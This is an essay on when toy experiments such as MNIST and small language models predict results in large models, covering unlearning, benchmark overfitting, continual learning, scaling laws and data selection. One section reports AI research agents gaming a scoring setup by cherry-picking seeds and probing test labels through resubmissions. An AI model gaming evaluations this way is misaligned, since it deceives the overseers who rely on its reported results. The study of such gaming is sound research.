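Unlearning methods train a model to appear ignorant of something, such as how to build a weapon. Most work by finetuning the model's outputs. Ideally, the model would then answer exactly like one that had never seen the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether such a model would really have lost the knowledge.

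Experiments with language models were slow, so two of the team, Leni Shor and Alex Infanger, first tried MNIST, using a design described in *Omniscaling to MNIST*. They wanted a network to forget the digits 2 to 9 but keep 0 and 1. They started with a base network that could classify all the digits and an oracle that had never been trained on 2 to 9. They finetuned the base network until its outputs almost equaled the oracle's on all the digits, then trained it on 2 to 9 again. It relearned those digits much more easily than the oracle learned them, and more easily than a network with random parameters did.

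Suppose one hidden unit detects the loop at the top of a 9, and a single weight connects it to the output for 9. Finetuning can suppress that answer by setting the weight to zero, which leaves the loop detector intact. The outputs then match those of a network with no loop detector, but this network has to relearn only one weight to recover the answer.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 100 million parameters. They trained it on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and trained an oracle on 1 billion tokens of English alone. Even after they finetuned the bilingual model to match the oracle, it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. They trained each model for up to 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean, and the finetuned model relearned faster at all ten learning rates they tried. They found the same result in a model with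 300 million parameters that was supposed to forget multiplication and division.

The remedy was distillation, training one model to imitate another. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with new random parameters to imitate the same oracle, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Distillation also helped when the teacher had gone through ordinary unlearning. A version that needs less computation adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. The advantage was less clear on an existing 2-billion-parameter model and a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. Relearning was slower, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two.

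These findings are consistent with subliminal learning. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher can acquire abilities that the teacher's outputs don't openly show, while a student with new random parameters apparently doesn't. A developer who uses distillation to remove a dangerous ability therefore has a reason to give the student new starting parameters.

### Existence, generality and size

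Both projects used MNIST to test a claim that a single example could refute. If subliminal learning occurs in a digit classifier, it can't be unique to language models. If one network matches the oracle's outputs and still relearns quickly, matching outputs doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. The fact that MNIST is easy hardly weakens either conclusion, and its difference from text strengthens the first. Chance isn't a serious worry either, because the gap between 55% and 10% is about 4,500 test digits, whereas performance claims on MNIST often depend on a handful of digits. The remaining doubts are about the experiments themselves. For example, the code could have a bug, or the match with the oracle might not have been close enough.

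An example of this kind shows that the effect occurs in at least one network, but not how many other networks show it. A digit classifier and a language model have so little in common that an effect found in both probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of either, unless it has a different cause in each. Even among language models, the evidence is uneven. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did.

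MNIST experiments are least informative about how large an effect will be in a large model. Nobody can convert 55% accuracy on digits into the rate at which a language model will name cats, or work out from how fast a classifier relearns the digit 7 how much training would restore dangerous knowledge in a frontier system. Lee and colleagues had to measure relearning in language models, and they used models far smaller than the largest ones.

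Counterexamples can also be overstated. Cloud recalls that the team wanted to call all unlearning methods untenable because they change what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The MNIST experiment doesn't prove that every finetuning method leaves knowledge behind in every network, and the team acknowledged that some other method might do better than imitating an oracle. Similarly, liminal training's failure on MNIST refutes the claim that it always prevents subliminal learning, but a developer who wants to use it on a large language model would still have to test it there.

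## How does research become overfitted to a toy setting?

When many researchers use one dataset for decades, their methods may overfit to its test images, so that scores fall on new images of the same kind. The methods may also overfit to the task itself, such as reading centred digits on black backgrounds. They can then score well on new digits but fail on other problems. Overfitting to the task matters more to anyone who hopes to use a method in a frontier system.

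### Fresh images for old benchmarks

Hundreds of papers report results on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. The 50,000 digits that MNIST's creators held back allow an unusually clean check, because they came from the same collection and nobody could have tuned a method on them. Yadav and Bottou trained several classifiers on the usual training images and tested them on both sets:

| Classifier | Error on the published 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
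|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a modern convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11, another modern convolutional network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three modern networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

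Every error rate rose, but by less than half a percentage point. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places in the ranking, and they had differed by just four misclassified digits on the published set. Even the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has very little to tune, did slightly worse, so the published digits may also just be a little easier.

After repeated testing, classifiers' rankings remain more reliable than their scores because the classifiers are tested on the same digits. In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. The second gets 40 digits right that the first misclassifies, but misclassifies 10 that the first gets right. We could conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's score is too wide to distinguish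 200 errors from 170.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 2,000 and 10,000 photographs respectively, by repeating the original collection and labelling steps. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

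If repeated tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost the least, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had already noticed in a first version of the experiment. On CIFAR-10 the scores in the later study roughly follow

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

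so a model that improves from 90% to 95% on the old images improves from about 79% to about 88% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues blame slightly harder photographs instead. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the original ImageNet scores came back almost exactly. Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, which makes overfitting to the test set look even less likely.

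These studies are reassuring about test sets, but they hold the task fixed. The recovered digits are centred, nearly black and white, and surrounded by black, like the published ones. A defence against adversarial attacks that just rounds each pixel would work equally well on all 60,000 digits and still be useless on photographs. A method that ranks first because it suits digits will still rank first when someone collects more digits, so the problem persists even when rankings are stable. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the kind of data is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set.

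### Many tries in one place

A researcher changes something and keeps the change if the score rises. On MNIST that can take seconds, so one person can try hundreds of changes in a week. Some of the changes they keep help networks learn in general, while others help only because of something peculiar to the digits, and the score rises either way. Testing with more random seeds and fresh digits would reveal a change that raised the score by luck, as in the earlier example of twenty variants, but not one that helps only on digits.

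Cloud gives fast feedback as one reason for working on MNIST, but it also lets researchers overfit to the setting quickly. In *Omniscaling to MNIST*, he warns that researchers easily fool themselves if they stay too long in one setting. He suspects this happened with some of the "foundational" results he lists in MNIST's favour, which would explain why many of them now seem irrelevant to understanding language models.

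A field can overfit even if no single researcher runs many experiments. Reviewers expect authors to report a new method's scores on the tests that earlier papers used, so authors develop methods that do well on those tests. This happened in continual learning research for several years.

### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and can't go back to the data from earlier ones. A hospital might have to delete old patient records, for example, but want its diagnostic system to retain what it learned from them. Ordinary training fails here because learning each new task overwrites the parameters the network used for the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

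Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. After each task, the program estimates how important each parameter was to it. While the network learns the next task, the program penalises changes to the important parameters:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × ½ Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ̂*ᵢ)².

Here *θ̂*ᵢ is the value of parameter *i* at the end of the old task, *F*ᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Each further task adds another penalty of the same form. To estimate *F*ᵢ, the program takes the gradient of the log-probability of the network's own prediction, squares it, and averages over the old training images. If λ is 1, moving a parameter by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty when its importance is 4, but only 0.00125 when its importance is 0.01. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing parameters that mattered little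 for the old one.

The usual test was permuted MNIST. For each task, the researcher draws one random reordering of the pixels and applies it to every image, so the digits look like static. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the test in 2013 to find out whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reattach to rearranged pixels. EWC does well on it. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), a network trained on ten permutations in turn averaged 94.3% accuracy across all ten with EWC and 78.5% without it.

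Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, object that permuted MNIST leaves out the hard part of continual learning. New situations usually look confusingly like old ones, so a network makes confident mistakes about them, and correcting those mistakes disturbs what it had learned. In permuted MNIST, each new task scrambles the pixels differently, so the images look like nothing the network has seen. It is as if someone randomly rewired every sensor on a Mars rover when it reached new terrain. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) measures the difference using entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain. Predictions on the second task had an average entropy of 0.45 on permuted MNIST, but 0.003 on a more realistic test called split MNIST.

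Split MNIST divides the digits into five pairs, and a network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. In most papers, the network was given the digit's pair at test time. A network shown a 1 then only has to choose between 0 and 1, even if it would otherwise have classified the digit as a 7. Farquhar and Gal point out that anyone with this information could train a separate classifier for each pair and would not need continual learning. Van de Ven and Tolias compared this version with two harder ones, in which the network isn't given the pair. In one, it only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd. In the other, it has to identify the digit.

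| Training method | Told the pair | Even or odd? | Which of ten digits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Replay of generated images | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| All the data at once | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

(The replay method trains a second network to produce imitations of old digits, and mixes them into the training data for each new task.)

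A network scores 20% if it recognises 8 and 9, the last pair it learned, but has forgotten the other eight digits. Farquhar and Gal saw the same collapse. On permuted MNIST, EWC's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 25.0% when the network also had to identify the permutation. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because van de Ven and Tolias searched a much wider range of values for λ than usual, and EWC did better than in several earlier reports when the network was told which pair each digit came from.

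The design of the experiment had misled the field, and a harder dataset would not have exposed the weakness. When Farquhar and Gal repeated the easy version of the split test with Fashion-MNIST, the methods still looked about equally good. Other groups had already used the same design with colour photographs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC outside MNIST, on a series of Atari games, but they let the network return to each game several times.

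Van de Ven and Tolias note that MNIST digits are easy to generate, and leave open whether replay would work as well with more complicated images. The harder MNIST test is therefore strong evidence against relying on EWC when the model isn't told which task it faces, but weak evidence for replay. The easy tests were still in use in 2024, when *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* proposed harder versions because methods told which task they faced already exceeded 99% on the classic ones.

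### Automated researchers on small models

AI systems can now go through the loop of trying and scoring much faster than people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in AI safety. If future systems are more capable than the people who supervise them, can they learn more from that supervision than the supervisors know? As a stand-in, a weak language model labels training examples for a stronger one. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

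PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Both are large next to a digit classifier, but they still allowed fast experiments, with each training run taking less than two hours. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

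Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

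The next test, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, found a gain of half a percentage point, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had reached 0.78 on the small models. They suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. They also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so they can't tell which change mattered. They still conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets the agents found them on.

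The set-up made such ideas easy to find. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the researchers describe the test set as "essentially" a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

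Transfer was more successful in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. For all ten behaviours, the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and on a benchmark the agents never saw.

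This time the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A separate program rejected code that used benchmark data.

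Chen and colleagues tested whether the number of benchmarks mattered. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where a negative value means it did worse than no training. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made large gains, but almost none of the improvement transferred. This is more direct evidence about overfitting to a task than the contrast between the April and August studies, which also differ in their problems and in the model behind the agents.

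The larger models in August were still small, and nobody has shown that these methods would have passed the test on a production model that failed in April. Chen and colleagues had agents improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with good results, but those agents developed their training data directly on that model, so the data didn't have to transfer from a smaller one. All ten winning methods also lowered scores on a test of instruction-following, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for half of them. The safety scores didn't capture this drop, and the capability check was too coarse to reject the methods.

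### Puzzles that may exist only in the toy

Researchers can also overfit their choice of questions to a toy setting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 position paper by Jeffares and van der Schaar, discusses surprising effects that each have their own literature. One is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Another is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone from the same starting weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that there is little evidence that many such effects occur in practical applications, and that explaining each as a separate puzzle is an inefficient way to make progress. They still support studying these effects, but as a way to test broad theories of how networks learn.

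The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Cloud lists among the results that MNIST helped to establish, also supports the case for more curiosity-driven work. Frankle and Carbin first demonstrated it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The original method failed in larger networks, but it worked when the pruned network started from weights saved early in training instead of the initial weights. To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues studied when a training run becomes stable enough that two copies, shown the data in different orders, still reach compatible solutions. That question applies to networks of any size. They reached it by taking a small-network puzzle seriously, although the useful part came from trying to reproduce the effect in larger networks.

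### Precautions

A researcher can guard against overfitting to a task by holding out a whole task, not just some test images, until the method is finished. The held-out task stops being an independent test once anyone uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to pick which leading method to study further, so they treated it as a validation set for that choice and used a separate behavioural audit as the test.

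Fixing the number of tries in advance and reporting them all also helps. A limit alone may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict cap, of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, stopped their agents from gaming the score. But stopping early may sacrifice little improvement. In the August study's audit of deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. Results for prompt injection were similar. The audit covered only four methods for each behaviour, so Chen and colleagues leave open whether the later gains are worthless or just too small to detect.

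The third precaution is to move to a second setting early, before hundreds of choices have adapted the method to the first. The new setting should remove whatever the method might be exploiting. For EWC, that was information about which task a digit came from, which researchers could have removed while still using MNIST.

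## When do small experiments predict large ones?

Trying a method in a second setting can reveal that it depends on the first setting. But the one that matters most is often a frontier system, which almost nobody can afford to train, so researchers have to argue from models they can train. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) use a framework from the social sciences to set out what such arguments assume.

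### An effect depends on the recipe

In this framework, a recipe is everything that a developer controls about a training run, including the architecture, the data and the learning rate. A treatment is a change to the recipe, such as adding dropout, and an outcome is whatever the researcher measures afterwards. The effect of treatment *a* on outcome *y* under recipe *ψ* is

τ(*a*, *y*; *ψ*) = E[*y*(*a*) | *ψ*] − E[*y*(∅) | *ψ*].

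The first term is the average outcome over repeated runs with the change, and the second is the average without it. In Hinton and colleagues' digit networks, dropout's effect on test error was about −0.5 percentage points. In language models that see their text only once, dropout raises the loss, so its effect is positive. The formula includes the recipe because dropout's effect depends on it.

To measure an effect directly in a frontier system, a developer would train the system several times with the change and several times without it. Five runs of each would cost about $4.9 billion, based on the estimated cost of Grok 4.

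A small experiment can go wrong in four ways. Its statistical validity is poor if the difference could be due to chance, like a gap of five images on MNIST. Its internal validity is poor if something other than the treatment caused the difference, such as more careful tuning of the new method. Its external validity is poor if the effect is real but differs under the training recipe the researcher cares about. Its construct validity is poor if the researcher changed or measured the wrong thing. König and colleagues give an example of poor construct validity from privacy research. Researchers want to know how much private text a language model leaks after pretraining, which shows it most documents once. To save money, they often finetune a pretrained model on the documents several times instead. Models memorise repeated text more thoroughly, so these experiments overestimate the leak.

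Another way to save money is to train a proxy model, a smaller model made with a scaled-down version of the same recipe. Small runs are cheap enough to repeat and control, which takes care of the first two kinds of validity. The researcher still has to assume that

τ(*a*, *y*; *ψ*) = τ(*a*, *y*; *ψ*′),

where *ψ*′ is the proxy's recipe, or at least that the two effects differ in a predictable way. More small runs give a more precise estimate of the right-hand side but no information about the left. Proxy models alone therefore can't establish external validity, and someone has to train larger models and compare. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this in 2024, when they accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. They also found that their fitted formulas changed with the training data. Where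 a direct check costs too much, researchers can fall back on theory, or on a record of which effects have carried over before.

### Digits and small language models

An MNIST classifier differs from a language model in data, objective and architecture as well as size, so if a method works on digits and fails on text, the researcher can't tell which difference was responsible. The intervention and the measured outcome often change too, so the two experiments may not test the same thing. For example, a researcher might make a classifier forget the digit 7 as a stand-in for making a language model forget how to build a weapon. Readers then have to accept that these are the same kind of forgetting before they consider whether the result would hold at scale.

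A language model with 100 million parameters can have the same architecture, objective and kind of training text as a large one, and the researcher can apply the same treatment and measure the same outcome. The main differences are the size of the model and the amount of text, so the argument has one large gap, scale, instead of the four or five in an argument from MNIST. Training at several sizes shows whether the effect grows or shrinks. The small model may still lack the later stages of training, and it can't show an ability that appears only in larger models.

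### Hundreds of settings for one small model

Many researchers consider language models with fewer than 100 million parameters too small to be reliable guides. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning instead. They tested whether scaling laws hold for models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, data or compute. The usual one is

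L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. Training compute *C* is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, and if the developer divides it between the two in the best way, the removable part of the loss is proportional to

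*C*^(−αβ/(α + β)).

If α and β were both 0.3, for example, the exponent would be −0.15, and ten times the compute would leave 71% of the removable loss.

Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested it on models with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size:

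| Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too much noise to fit a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Most other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate during training made the predictions much more precise, but the law was recognisable without it.

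Small models need so many tries because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a share *p* of combinations is that good, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Four tries find one 73% of the time at 134 million parameters but 28% of the time at 4 million, where it takes 16 tries to reach 73%.

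Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods in the smaller model and tries four combinations for each. The chance that exactly one of them gets a near-best setting is 2 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 40%. The method that gets it will probably look better.

The digit network from the first section is about 40 times smaller than the smallest of these models and has a much easier task, so it may not be equally sensitive. A researcher can check this quickly, since Cloud's 15 seconds of computing would be enough to try 256 combinations.

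### Where to put a layer

Lourie and colleagues then tried the approach on the question of where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. The field had taken almost three years to settle this. The original 2017 design placed the layers after each block adds its output to its input (post-norm). In 2018 researchers moved them to the start of the block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The field settled on pre-norm only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis.

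For the new comparison, Lourie and colleagues trained 511 post-norm models with 4 million parameters, 512 with 34 million and 128 with 134 million, as well as 128 pre-norm models of each size. If the data grows in step with the parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters then costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The cost of the whole comparison, in billion-parameter runs, was

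256/64 + 640/1,024 + 639/65,536 ≈ 4.6.

The 639 smallest models together cost about 1% of one such run.

Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested. At larger sizes, pre-norm was predicted to stay ahead if both designs had the same *E*, but if each had its own, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm did better. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better in the range where the fit was most reliable. They already knew the accepted answer, so this is weaker evidence for their approach than a correct prediction about an open question would be.

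Uncertainty about *E* affects any long extrapolation, because in very large models the other two terms are small and the predicted loss is mostly *E*. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of *E* varied widely. The law predicted the loss well at 268 million parameters, eight times as large as any model used to fit it. By Nesov's guesses, the largest models of 2026 are tens of thousands of times larger still.

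Lourie and colleagues also limit their advice to changes in the model. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so a researcher can use loss to compare models' abilities. This doesn't hold when the data changes.

### Carrying a learning rate to a wider network

Tuning a small model is of limited use if the best settings are different for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and varied the width, the number of units in each hidden layer. As the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed about tenfold, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest. A researcher who tested a new method at both widths with one learning rate might conclude that the method doesn't scale, when only the learning rate was wrong.

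Their solution, maximal update parametrization, adjusts the initial weights and learning rates of each layer to the width. The aim is that a training step changes the activations in every layer by about the same amount however wide the network is. For a network trained with Adam, the rule for the weights between two hidden layers is

learning rate at width *n* = learning rate at width *n*₀ × *n*₀/*n*.

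If 0.001 is the best rate at width 256, the rule gives 0.001/16 = 0.0000625 at width 4,096.

The rule follows from the fact that each Adam step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. A unit in the second hidden layer adds up one product of weight and activation for every unit in the first. If the activations are about 1 and the weight changes all push the sum in the same direction, one step changes the sum by about the width times the learning rate. At width 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is 256 × 0.001 = 0.256. At width 4,096, the same rate would change the sum by 4.1, which could easily disrupt training, while the corrected rate changes it by 4,096 × 0.0000625 = 0.256 again. Weights from the input don't need the correction, because the number of inputs doesn't grow with the width. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would fix the hidden layers but make the input layer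 learn too slowly.

Yang and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size and about as well as one twice as large. This may not be due to the copied settings alone, because the new model also represented word positions differently and used more precise arithmetic. Their translation experiments are easier to interpret. When they copied settings from a model a quarter as wide, training failed without the correction for width. With the correction, the larger model's translation quality score was typically within 0.1 points of the score of about 35 that it got with the standard settings.

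Theory supports the step from small to large here, but only for some settings. The right amount of dropout or weight decay depends on how much data there is as well as the size of the model, so it doesn't transfer reliably. Yang and colleagues also warn that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks, so the best learning rate on MNIST is not a reliable guide to the best one for a language model.

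### Choosing text with small models

Developers of frontier systems routinely use small proxy models to choose training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether the same data suits small and large models. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text and measured their loss on six test sets. The collections that gave a low loss at 57 million parameters generally also did at 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute.

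On two benchmarks, the small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked those of the large model. This partly answers the commenter who thought MNIST models too simple to be a good guide, because a model's loss can show which data would help a stronger model even when the weaker one can't perform the task. But Khaddaj and colleagues could know this only because they had also trained the stronger model.

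The agreement was weaker for models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute than the largest model. These small models were poor predictors on two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Selecting individual passages was also harder than comparing whole collections. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to pick training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to fall once the proxies used only a quarter of that model's compute, though the selected text always beat a random selection.

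A developer choosing between two collections of training data mostly wants to know how often a small experiment identifies the better one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at a billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some mistakes were hard to avoid because repeated runs of the same large model could differ by a couple of percentage points.

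An 80% success rate gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If two collections seem equally promising beforehand, the odds are 4 to 1 that the one that wins in the small model is also better at a billion parameters. This ratio comes from over a thousand trained models, unlike the MNIST pass rates used earlier, which were invented for illustration.

The success rate varied greatly between benchmarks. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the large models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models hardly helped. On two programming benchmarks, small models solved so few problems that counting correct answers gave almost no information. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, about 80% of decisions were right. The same change didn't help on two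 mathematics benchmarks.

They also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to results from several small sizes and extrapolating. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. Extrapolation can in principle detect that one collection will overtake another in larger models, which a ranking at one size can't, but it also adds error, as Lourie and colleagues found with *E*.

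### How a fair comparison can mislead

Magnusson and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every collection at a given model size. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out that developers tune a large model's settings to suit the data they have chosen, so the best collection is the one that does best after its own tuning. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on a collection of web text and on a version with more of the repetitive text removed. The original did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

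A single training step shows how this can happen. If *g* is the gradient on the training text, *g*ᵥ the gradient on the test text, *H* the curvature of the test loss and *η* the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by about

−*η* *g*ᵥ · *g* + ½*η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

The first term is larger when a step that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers it on the test text. The second is the loss added by overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose *g*ᵥ · *g* is 1.0 for collection A and 0.8 for collection B, and *g*ᵀ*Hg* is 20 for A and 4 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the test loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0078. At 0.05, A lowers it by 0.025 and B by 0.035, so the ranking reverses.

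Wang and colleagues tested 23 collections in over 20,000 training runs and tuned the large models separately for each collection. They compared the small and large models' rankings of the collections using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with learning rates below 0.0001. They recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

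Lourie and colleagues tried hundreds of settings at each size, while Wang and colleagues recommend one deliberately low learning rate. Both approaches can be right because they suit different comparisons. At a very low learning rate, the ranking of datasets depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the test text, which is a good guide to the value of the data. The advantage of a new optimizer or architecture may appear only over a full training run at a good learning rate, so the low-rate method would probably be a poor test of one.

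### Toy tasks with a record of prediction

Researchers can use the same method to measure how well a toy task predicts large-scale results. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) designed six tasks to test abilities they thought a language model needs. In the recall task, a network reads a list of arbitrary pairs, such as "a 4, b 7, c 1", and has to produce 7 when b appears again. The pairs change from list to list, so the network can't memorise them and has to look back at the list. One harder version adds irrelevant tokens, and another makes the items in each pair several tokens long. In the other three tasks, the network copies selected tokens in order, compresses a sequence into a single token from which it can be rebuilt, or memorises a fixed set of pairs.

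They tested 21 architectures in networks with only two blocks, which trained in minutes. Each score was an average over several levels of difficulty, with longer lists, larger vocabularies or less training data. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every architecture on every task. They also equalized memory size across the architectures that store what they have read in a fixed-size memory, so that none could score higher just by having more memory.

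To test whether the toy-task scores predict how well larger models perform, Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They estimated the perplexity each architecture could reach at each compute budget with the best balance of model size and training data. Architectures with higher average scores on the toy tasks tended to have lower perplexity. The relationship was strongest among successive versions of one design, Hyena, which mostly uses long convolutions where a transformer compares tokens directly. It was noisier across different families of architecture, so the tasks are better for refining a design than for choosing between families.

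The memorisation task did not predict the results of large experiments, probably because all the architectures scored nearly the same on it. MNIST has the same weakness when researchers use it to compare good networks. Whether a small experiment predicts a large one also depends on the target task. When Poli and colleagues trained models on single bytes instead of words and pieces of words, the ranking of the architectures changed, and the transformer fell behind designs it had beaten or matched on ordinary tokens.

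### The measurement that MNIST lacks

Poli and colleagues compared results on the recall task with those of hundreds of language models. This makes the task more useful than classifying handwritten digits, even though a six-item recall list looks even less like a language model's work than a digit does. The data studies are useful for the same reason. Magnusson and colleagues can give a success rate for predictions from a 150-million-parameter model because they trained the billion-parameter models too.

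The results that Cloud and Greydanus cite in favour of MNIST include no comparable figure. The comparison of four learning rules by Bartunov and colleagues comes closest, since the rules ranked in the same order on MNIST and on ImageNet. But four rules are too few to estimate a correlation, and the larger task was classifying photographs.

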